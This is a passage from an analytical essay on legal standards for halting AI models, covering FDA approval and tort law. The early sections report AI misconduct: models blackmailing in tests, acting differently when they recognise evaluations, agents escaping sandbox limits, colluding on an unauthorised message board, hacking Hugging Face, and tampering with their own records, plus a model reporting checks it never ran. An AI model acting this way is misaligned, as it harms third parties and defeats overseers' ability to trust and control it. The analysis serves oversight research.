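The value of a clean test result depends on whether the model can tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a more recent comparison of two Claude Opus versions by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who relied on those remarks would have thought the newer model was less aware of tests.

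The 45.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would call a real conversation a test. Recognizing a test is not a sign of bad intent, since models learn from text that includes a lot about AI testing. The concern is that they behave differently when they recognize one. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the testers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

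This comparison alone does not show that recognizing the test caused the good behavior. The model might have called the scenario a test in just the runs where it was already less inclined to blackmail anyone. Experiments that intervene on the model's reasoning are more convincing. In work that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites, researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed.

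In the worked file, the probability that the model is dangerous stood at 19% before the rerun with a working tool. If the rerun finds nothing and the model cannot recognize tests, that probability falls to about 3%, and most people would close the file. If a dangerous model would recognize 45.5% of tests and behave well whenever it did, a clean rerun lowers the probability only to 12%. If it would recognize 90% of them, the probability stays at 19%.

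If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens a bad result much less than a clean one, because the model still misbehaved. A developer that cites clean results in its defense should therefore have to report how often the model recognized those tests, and preferably rerun some of them with material from real use.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious incident to date happened during a test but affected a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards and found unauthorized ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI had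 not intended to release carried out most of the activity. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning is strong evidence against one innocent explanation, that they thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise. OpenAI quotes an agent that described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and METR found that agents joined in despite recognizing that the attack was out of scope.

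In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that the behavior was misaligned but calls the situation an "outlier scenario". It explains that the models had learned to cheat on hard tasks and that some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

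This is strong evidence about what triggered the behavior, but it does not excuse the behavior. Customers also give models impossible tasks, usually by accident. OpenAI reports that in May an agent in training could not open the links it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. The developer's defense in the Friday case has the same weakness. The broken tool may well explain why the model invented its checks, but tools also break in payroll offices, where the model could invent checks again.

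OpenAI's better argument is that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT can make this misconduct much rarer. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same exercise, and found that these protections can reduce the rate more than 100-fold. For a regulator who must show that a deployed product poses a material risk, this result matters more than what the research model did without them. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

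Investigators can disagree about agents' motives even when they can read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the automated scorer worked than for the answers. METR's counts also depended heavily on definitions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, while looser criteria gave about 50%. Agents had also made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts, so a tribunal could not treat the logs as a perfect record.

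METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. They could not run the main model, and according to OpenAI its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident. The investigators therefore could not reproduce the behavior under other conditions, which METR considers necessary for finding causes, according to the news site The Decoder. An order to halt a model should let investigators run it in isolation, because that is the best way to find out whether the halt was justified.

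OpenAI had already faced a small version of the regulator's decision on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and to agents using internal software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

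The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. A misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. This innocent explanation is only partial, because the misconfiguration did not make the models use that access to enter other people's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

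Anthropic's search also shows that finding nothing in a search may prove little. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it should have included. When Anthropic reviewed that set in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If a regulator had asked in July whether there were any more incidents, Anthropic would have said no in good faith and been wrong.

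How much these incidents should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that models had cheated on benchmarks for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so in one sense the breach was nothing new. It still describes the breach as a misaligned AI going rogue and rejects milder descriptions. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was surprised by the breach and called it a major warning shot. Seeing such behavior should change the estimate of someone who gave it a 5% chance much more than that of someone who gave it 90%.

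### Chimpanzees and scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from within the UK AI Security Institute, is the most pointed criticism of this research. It compares studies of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape-language researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed the videotapes and concluded in 1979 that Nim was largely imitating his teachers.

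The comparison is fair for many constructed tests, in which the testers write the part the model plays. It also applies to some descriptions of real incidents. METR's report, for example, describes agents as expressing "great excitement" when they found the message board. A tribunal could guard against this by asking witnesses to describe what a model did, without words such as "wanted" or "lied", before they argue about why. In the Friday case, the neutral description is that 14 reports mentioned checks that never happened.

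The criticism dates from July 2025, and some of the later evidence is less open to it. The experiments that edited a model's reasoning changed one thing and measured the effect, which is impossible with anecdotes. Google also had a comparison run. The Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents, and nobody had assigned them a role that called for attacking another company.

The stronger reply is that a regulator who only has to show a material risk does not have to settle whether the model is scheming, whereas researchers taught Nim to sign in order to find out whether he understood grammar. Motive still matters for predicting what the model will do in new situations, since a model that cheats only when a task is impossible is easier to manage than one that cheats whenever it predicts it won't be caught. But a statute that requires proof of intent to deceive would make the regulator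 prove the kind of claim about a mind that the ape researchers failed to prove.

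## Drug approval: the sponsor must show safety

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The FDA can refuse approval without proving that the drug is dangerous. Once it has approved a drug, the FDA must produce new evidence before the company, called the sponsor, has to defend the drug again. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have the approval stage in mind, but the model in the Friday case is already on sale and would be at the stage after approval.

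### Before sale

Congress built this system after two disasters. In the first, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 patients. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process* describes how these deaths led to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the first law to require evidence of safety before sale. Under that act, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

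In the early 1960s, doctors found that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. It was not yet on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept telling the sponsor that its safety data were inadequate. She had no evidence about birth defects, but she did not need any because the sponsor had to show that the drug was safe.

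The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required sponsors to show effectiveness as well. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section (21 U.S.C. § 355), nobody may sell a new drug without an approved application, which must include full reports of the safety investigations. The FDA must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell.

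The sponsor must provide "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect stated on its label. This definition specifies a kind of evidence and leaves the degree of certainty to the experts. Safety is relative, because all drugs have adverse effects. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a drug is safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs.

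In a typical trial, the sponsor randomly assigns patients to the drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. It then compares the two groups on an endpoint chosen in advance. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive, while a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, only predicts one of those things. Comparing against a control group helps separate the drug's effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway and from the effects of patients' and doctors' expectations.

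### Holds during trials

The FDA can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold. For the earliest trials in people, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows a hold if the FDA finds that subjects face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". Officials need not find that the drug has hurt anyone, and the regulation does not specify how sure they must be of the risk. The FDA can also impose a hold if the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risks.

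During a hold, the sponsor may not give the drug to new subjects. Patients already in the trial normally stop taking it, but the FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold* notes that the agency can let them continue for their safety. A halt on an AI model might need the same exception, for example for a hospital that cannot switch systems immediately.

Drug law makes a temporary hold on research easier to impose than a permanent end to the whole program, consistent with the cost formula. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the FDA must generally propose termination and let the sponsor respond before ending a program. It usually tries informal talks or a hold before proposing termination.

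### Withdrawal after approval

A trial of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so some dangers appear only after approval. The FDA may then withdraw the approval if new evidence, together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". The agency once argued that this wording required it to prove little before the sponsor had to show safety again. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974).

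The drug was DES, a synthetic estrogen that made cattle gain weight faster and was a known carcinogen. Two companies sold it as pellets implanted in the animals' ears. The FDA's approved test had found no residues in the meat. The Department of Agriculture then ran a study with radioactively tagged pellets and found residues 120 days after implantation. On April 27, 1973, the FDA disclosed these results and withdrew approval of the pellets without a hearing.

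The companies responded much as the developer does in the Friday case. They argued that the residues were an artifact of the test, caused by impurities in the specially made test pellets, and offered expert opinion that the residues were harmless. The court held that the FDA first had to present evidence that ordinary commercial pellets caused the residues and that the residues posed some potential hazard. Only then would the companies have to show that the pellets were safe. Because they had raised real disputes on both points, the FDA owed them a hearing, and the pellets could stay on the market until it held one.

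The court required the agency to produce "some evidence of the relationship between the residue and safety", which is a burden of production. Lawyers sometimes summarize this as raising serious questions about safety. Once the agency meets that burden, the burden of showing safety returns to the sponsor, who can lose even if nobody proves that the drug does harm. The case concerned animal drugs, but the provision for human drugs, 21 U.S.C. § 355(e), has nearly the same wording.

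This procedure can be slow. The FDA later banned DES, and the same court upheld the ban in November 1980 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Rhone-Poulenc, Inc., Hess & Clark Division v. Food and Drug Administration*, 1981), more than seven years after the study with tagged pellets. The law allows an immediate suspension for an "imminent hazard" to health, but the FDA had said it had no reason to believe the pellets were a public health hazard.

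The Friday case would come out differently at each stage.

| Stage | What the law would require | Result for the payroll model |
|---|---|---|
| Application for approval | The developer shows that the model is safe | Refusal, because tests with a broken tool cannot show that the model reports honestly |
| Trial with a few users | The regulator finds an unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to assess it | Probably a hold |
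| On sale | The regulator produces new evidence bearing on safety, and the developer must then show safety | A hearing, with the model on sale in the meantime |

The rule for effectiveness is different, because the 1962 amendments also let the FDA withdraw a drug for "a lack of substantial evidence" that it works, as the Fourth Circuit explained in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). Drugs that had been on sale for years had to meet a standard that did not exist when the FDA let them onto the market. A legislature that introduced approval for AI would have to decide whether to apply its new standard to existing models.

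### How many bad drugs to approve

Sponsors usually design a trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, it was 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so by this measure the usual limit is too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

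*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, sets out the method. It puts the harm of taking an ineffective drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient, based on US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. It sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The calculation assumes that the drug is equally likely to work or not. It also includes harm to patients in the trial and harm from delay.

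The last column below shows how likely a drug must be to work before the FDA should approve it. These thresholds come from applying the report's earlier formula to the same costs.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Approve if the probability that it works exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
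| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

Even under the lenient threshold for pancreatic cancer, only about 22% of approved drugs would be ineffective if half of the candidates work.

The calculation's main weakness is that it uses the same side-effect figure for every drug. It also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on ineffective drugs. Still, it makes a good case against a single threshold for all products. By the same reasoning, a regulator should tolerate more risk from an AI model that does something valuable and hard to replace than from one that drafts advertisements. The analogy is weaker when a model can harm people who don't use it, because a failed cancer drug mostly harms people who chose to take it and might have benefited.

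### One trial or two

The FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one, together with confirmatory evidence such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. They acknowledge that a second trial cuts the chance of a false success for an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but argue that modern biology provides other ways to tell whether a drug works.

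Whether the second trial is worthwhile depends heavily on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates do, and that each trial detects nine in ten of the drugs that work. Requiring a second trial then blocks about 12 useless drugs and 45 good ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 work, it blocks about 22 useless drugs and nine good ones. The corresponding base rate for AI models is unknown.

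The change is smaller than it sounds. Since 1997, Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals from 2017 onward already most often rested on a single study. In June, the FDA issued draft guidance supporting the new default, and comments closed on September 22, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The leaders of the European Medicines Agency objected to making one trial a "rigid, default position".

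Former FDA officials also criticized how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). By July the acting commissioner was telling Congress that two other journal articles by Prasad and Makary were not agency policy (Al-Faruque 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). Makary had resigned in May, and the acting commissioner has since resigned too (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The amount of evidence that sponsors need can therefore change considerably without a change in the statute. A legislature that wanted a stable standard for AI would have to specify more than "substantial evidence".

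Prasad and Makary would still consider requiring a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measures only a surrogate outcome. Both conditions apply to current tests for misalignment, so even supporters of the one-trial default have reason to want more than one test from an AI developer.

### An "FDA for AI"

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine proposals to license advanced AI models. They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They warn that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly because regulators would struggle to define the product and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. Risks can also spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They don't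 reject the idea, but think regulators should first learn from other AI rules and from better tests.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is more optimistic and proposes a scheme modeled mainly on aircraft certification. Only the largest AI projects would be covered, and they would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment. Monitoring would continue afterward. Salvador admits that it is hard to define the standard a model must meet to be ready for deployment and hard to run reliable experiments on it, two problems that drug law has mostly settled.

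In 2026, a dispute arose at the White House over an "FDA for AI." The phrase is a poor basis for an argument because it could mean a ban on selling unapproved models, a power to put trials on hold, or a power to reopen an approval when new evidence appears. Someone could sensibly oppose the first and support the other two.

### Endpoints, controls and stable products

A drug-style trial could work fairly well for ordinary misreporting. In the trial suggested earlier, accountants at 50 client companies check every payment. That trial would only need to add a control group of companies randomly assigned to keep their existing software. The number of wrong payments that the software reported as correct would be a clinical endpoint, because it measures the harm itself. The control group would show whether the model is worse than what the companies would otherwise use.

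Rarer and more serious misconduct is much harder to measure, because no regulator can let models attack other companies and count how often they do it. Testers have to use surrogates, such as bad behavior in constructed scenarios. The FDA accepts some surrogates for drugs, and a few have proved reliable. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukemia drug approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. National data later showed a dramatic drop in mortality as doctors adopted it. No surrogate for serious misalignment has a comparable record. For example, Google's accidental experiment suggests that words about shortcuts would be a bad surrogate for actual shortcuts.

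A developer could instead show that its new model does no worse in tests than an older one. In its guidance on such comparisons for drugs, the FDA warns that two drugs may do equally well because both work or because neither does. Two models with the same score on a deception test may likewise be equally honest or equally good at recognizing the test.

A deeper difficulty with the control group is that statisticians do not know how a misaligned model will behave in a test. They can limit false approvals of drugs to 2.5% because they know that patients on an inert drug should do about as well as those on a placebo. Suppose a test would catch 97.5% of dangerous models that could not recognize it. If a dangerous model recognizes 45.5% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, as in the earlier example, its chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 47%. A second test would reduce this to 22%,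 but only if recognizing one test does not make the model more likely to recognize the other. Drug trials often conceal from patients and doctors who is getting the drug, but an AI trial would also have to keep the model from recognizing that it is being tested.

Testing a model with a thousand users also provides less evidence than testing a drug on a thousand patients, because the patients' bodies all differ, whereas the users run copies of the same system in different situations. If a kind of task that was missing from the trial makes the model misbehave, every copy given that task may fail in the same way.

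Finally, the FDA approves a particular drug for a particular use, and next year's tablets will contain the same chemical. AI developers change their models often, and customers connect them to new tools. Approval would also have to cover the instructions and software around a model, since OpenAI found that these can make misconduct much rarer. Drug law offers a partial solution, because a sponsor seeking to sell an approved drug at a new dose can sometimes rely on the earlier evidence if there is a scientific justification. An AI regulator could accept a short set of tests for small updates, although it would need a way to tell which updates are small.

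The clinical hold looks like the most useful part of drug law for AI. It applies while a product is still under study, and officials can impose it when they lack the information to judge the risk. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test of a model that OpenAI had not intended to release. For a hold to work with AI, developers would have to tell the regulator about risky internal tests in advance, as drug sponsors do before they test a new drug on people.

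## Tort suits and injunctions: the party alleging harm must prove it

When a product needs no approval, people who think it is dangerous can go to court. Unlike in drug law, the person alleging harm, the plaintiff, must prove the case, usually by a preponderance of the evidence. The defendant can win without showing that the product is safe. Most of these suits fall under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they have wrongfully caused. Courts can also issue injunctions, the closest thing in private law to a halt, which order someone to do something or stop doing it.

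### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose the model from the Friday case also works in a pharmacy. It reports a dosage check that it never ran, and a patient falls ill. To win a negligence suit against the developer, the patient must prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care, it breached that duty, the breach caused her illness, and she suffered damage. The Friday file alone would not support a suit for damages, however strong its evidence of misalignment, because nobody has reported any harm.

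Developers often dispute that they owed a duty. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone. Breach is also hard to prove, because a careful developer can still produce a misaligned model. The patient would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, such as testing the model with broken tools.

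Plaintiffs can also argue that the model is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed in a case about the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot. The company later settled. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected chatbot makers' defenses under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. More than 20 suits against OpenAI were pending by June 2026. The early rulings show little about what plaintiffs must do to prove their claims, because judges at that stage assume the allegations are true.

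Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff, often require stronger proof. California and many other states require clear and convincing evidence of malice or similarly serious misconduct, and Colorado requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer knowingly ignored the danger, the patient can recover her medical costs but probably not punitive damages.

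### Causation

When the science is uncertain, courts separate general causation (whether a thing can cause this kind of harm at all) from specific causation (whether it did so in the plaintiff's case). For specific causation, some courts require evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk. This is because, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, it caused (R − 1) / R of the cases among exposed people, which exceeds half only when R is above 2.

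Suppose pharmacies with ordinary software make five dosing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and pharmacies with the model make eight. The model accounts for three of every eight errors at the pharmacies that use it, or 37.5%. Under a strict doubling rule, every patient loses, and the developer pays nothing for thousands of errors that its model caused. If pharmacies with the model made 12 errors per 10,000, the model's share would be 58% and every patient would win, including those whose errors would have happened anyway. Other courts treat the doubling of risk as only one piece of evidence, since a patient may have more specific proof.

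Plaintiffs can often prove which action by an AI system harmed them, because software agents usually leave logs, whereas asbestos leaves no record of which fiber caused a tumor. Logs can show, for example, that a model skipped a patient's dosage check and reported one anyway. It is harder to connect the harm to the developer's carelessness, which depends on whether the model would still have made up the check if the developer had trained it differently. Nobody can determine that by inspecting the model's parameters, and retraining a large model to find out would cost more than most claims are worth.

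Causation is easier to prove when the developer left out a known safeguard. In a test, OpenAI found that the protections around its models could reduce one kind of misconduct more than 100-fold. If that figure held in ordinary use, the lack of those protections would account for about 99 in 100 such incidents. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although developers can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

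### Expert witnesses

Federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told them to check that the expert's methods are reliable. They can ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other scientists accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its requirements. The drafters made this change because some judges had been leaving questions about reliability to the jury.

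Some evidence of misalignment would have trouble passing this test. An engineer could testify that 14 reports describe checks that do not appear in the logs. But an expert who wanted to testify that a probe had detected deception would need to know how often the probe is wrong about the model in question, and that error rate is usually unknown. In a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, an agency may accept any oral or documentary evidence, though it should exclude what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. A regulator could therefore halt a model partly on evidence that a federal court would exclude from a jury trial.

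### Moving the burden

Courts sometimes help plaintiffs when the defendant holds the evidence or created the danger. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, who had no way of finding out why. The court allowed him to win because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In most American states, it lets the jury infer carelessness but leaves the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff. It would probably do little to help a plaintiff suing an AI developer, because models make up false information even when their developers are careful.

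In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired it, so Summers could not show that either one probably had. The California Supreme Court made each of them prove that he was not responsible. Neither could, so both were liable. The same reasoning might apply if two developers carelessly removed their agents' safeguards and nobody could tell which agent had broken into a hospital's records. But Summers still had to prove that both men were careless, so the case does not help someone who cannot prove carelessness.

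The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the hormone DES during pregnancy could not identify which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover from each company according to its share of the market, unless that company proved that it could not have made the pills.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Such people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activity is "abnormally dangerous". Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) the same way. Courts usually consider whether an activity is common and whether it stays dangerous when people take care. Using AI is now very common,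 but only a few companies develop frontier models. Weil's case is stronger on whether the danger remains despite care, since nobody knows how to make such a model reliably safe. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and damage.

The European Union has gone further in helping plaintiffs with complex products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the plaintiff can instead show that this is likely. The court then presumes it, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence. But the directive provides for compensating individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, and does not give anyone the power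 to halt a model.

### Orders against harm that has not happened

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that a court makes before deciding the case. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California, which they believed was injuring whales and other marine mammals. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury. Lower courts restricted the sonar while the case went on, partly because they required plaintiffs who were likely to win to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

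The Supreme Court found this too lenient. Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. The Court removed the restrictions the Navy had challenged because it judged that realistic training mattered more than any likely harm to the plaintiffs' interests. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong case makes up for a lower probability of harm.

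Judge Richard Posner applied the formula described earlier to preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). He wrote that a court should grant one if P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d, where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, H_p is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and H_d is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. A 40% chance of a grave harm could easily satisfy this formula, but it would fail the *Winter* test, which requires irreparable harm to be likely. The *Winter* test therefore works badly for catastrophes that are irreparable but unlikely.

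In *Winter*, the Court thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". This may help future plaintiffs, because someone suing over a new AI model could argue that less is known about it than about sonar.

In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a federal agency seeking a temporary order against an employer, because Congress had not clearly provided a different one. Some emergency statutes do set a different test, and a bill that sends an AI regulator to court, as Anthropic's draft does, should specify which test applies.

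### Reserve Mining

The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) shows what a court can do when nobody can prove that harm is probable. Reserve crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The federal government sued in February 1972, initially over ordinary water pollution. In June 1973, the plaintiffs presented evidence that the waste contained asbestos-like fibers, and that the same fibers were in the air of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth.

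Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled large amounts of it, but nobody knew whether swallowing it was dangerous, or how much was safe. More than 100 witnesses testified during the 139-day trial. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibers in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. But he had assumed twice as many fibers in the water as the trial court found, and an expert for Reserve reached a far lower figure.

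The trial court also ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents, with Houston residents as a control group. The plaintiffs' main medical witness, Irving Selikoff, said beforehand that if the study found no appreciable quantity of fibers, he would conclude there was no danger so far. It found virtually none. The plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to settle the matter. The appeals court agreed that the study was not conclusive but gave it some weight. AI testers could avoid this kind of dispute by stating in advance what a clean result would prove and when they would disregard it.

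In April 1974, the trial judge in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company*, Miles Lord, ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing it. He found a serious health hazard, though he accepted that nobody could measure its extent. The appeals court suspended the order two days later. In March 1975, it ruled that harm was not more likely than not, but that the fibers raised "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That was enough for an injunction because the main water pollution statute applied to discharges "endangering" health, which the court took to include potential harm. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove a risk to health, but not that anyone would get cancer.

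The remedy was much milder than Judge Lord's. The court held that closing the plant immediately was an abuse of discretion, because the danger was not imminent and the economic damage was certain. Reserve had 3,367 employees in 1970 and was now offering to spend $243 million to move its waste onto land and filter its emissions. The court gave it a reasonable time to do so, or a year to close if Minnesota offered no acceptable site. Reserve had to start reducing its air emissions immediately, because the evidence of danger from inhaling fibers was stronger. Either side could ask for a different timetable if new scientific evidence appeared, and the affected towns were to keep their filtered water in the meantime.

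The compromise was slow to end the dumping. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976), the Eighth Circuit removed the trial judge for bias and for disregarding its earlier ruling. The dumping ended only in 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*. Five more years at the old rate would have put about 120 million more tons into the lake. According to the same account, Reserve had claimed that disposal on land was impossible, until subpoenaed documents showed that it had already studied the idea.

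*Reserve Mining* is a better model for AI than *Winter* because it separates the evidence needed to issue any order from the evidence needed for an immediate shutdown. On the Friday evidence, a court following *Reserve Mining* might require accountants to check every payment and give the developer a deadline to fix the false reports. But Reserve knew how to stop polluting and only had to pay for it. A developer may not know how to fix a misaligned model, so the order would need to state what happens if the model isn't fixed by the deadline. The deadline would also have to be much shorter than Reserve's, because most models would be off the market within five years.

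The court's weighing of costs is also open to criticism. It compared "unpredictable health effects" with the "clearly predictable" costs of closing the plant. If judges give too much weight to predictability, they will nearly always decide against a halt, since a developer can produce sales figures and its opponents can only produce estimates.

### The November 2026 suit

Four nonprofit groups are now seeking a much broader order. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco on November 12, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. According to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), the groups want a judge to halt the development and deployment of new models until the companies can address potentially catastrophic risks.

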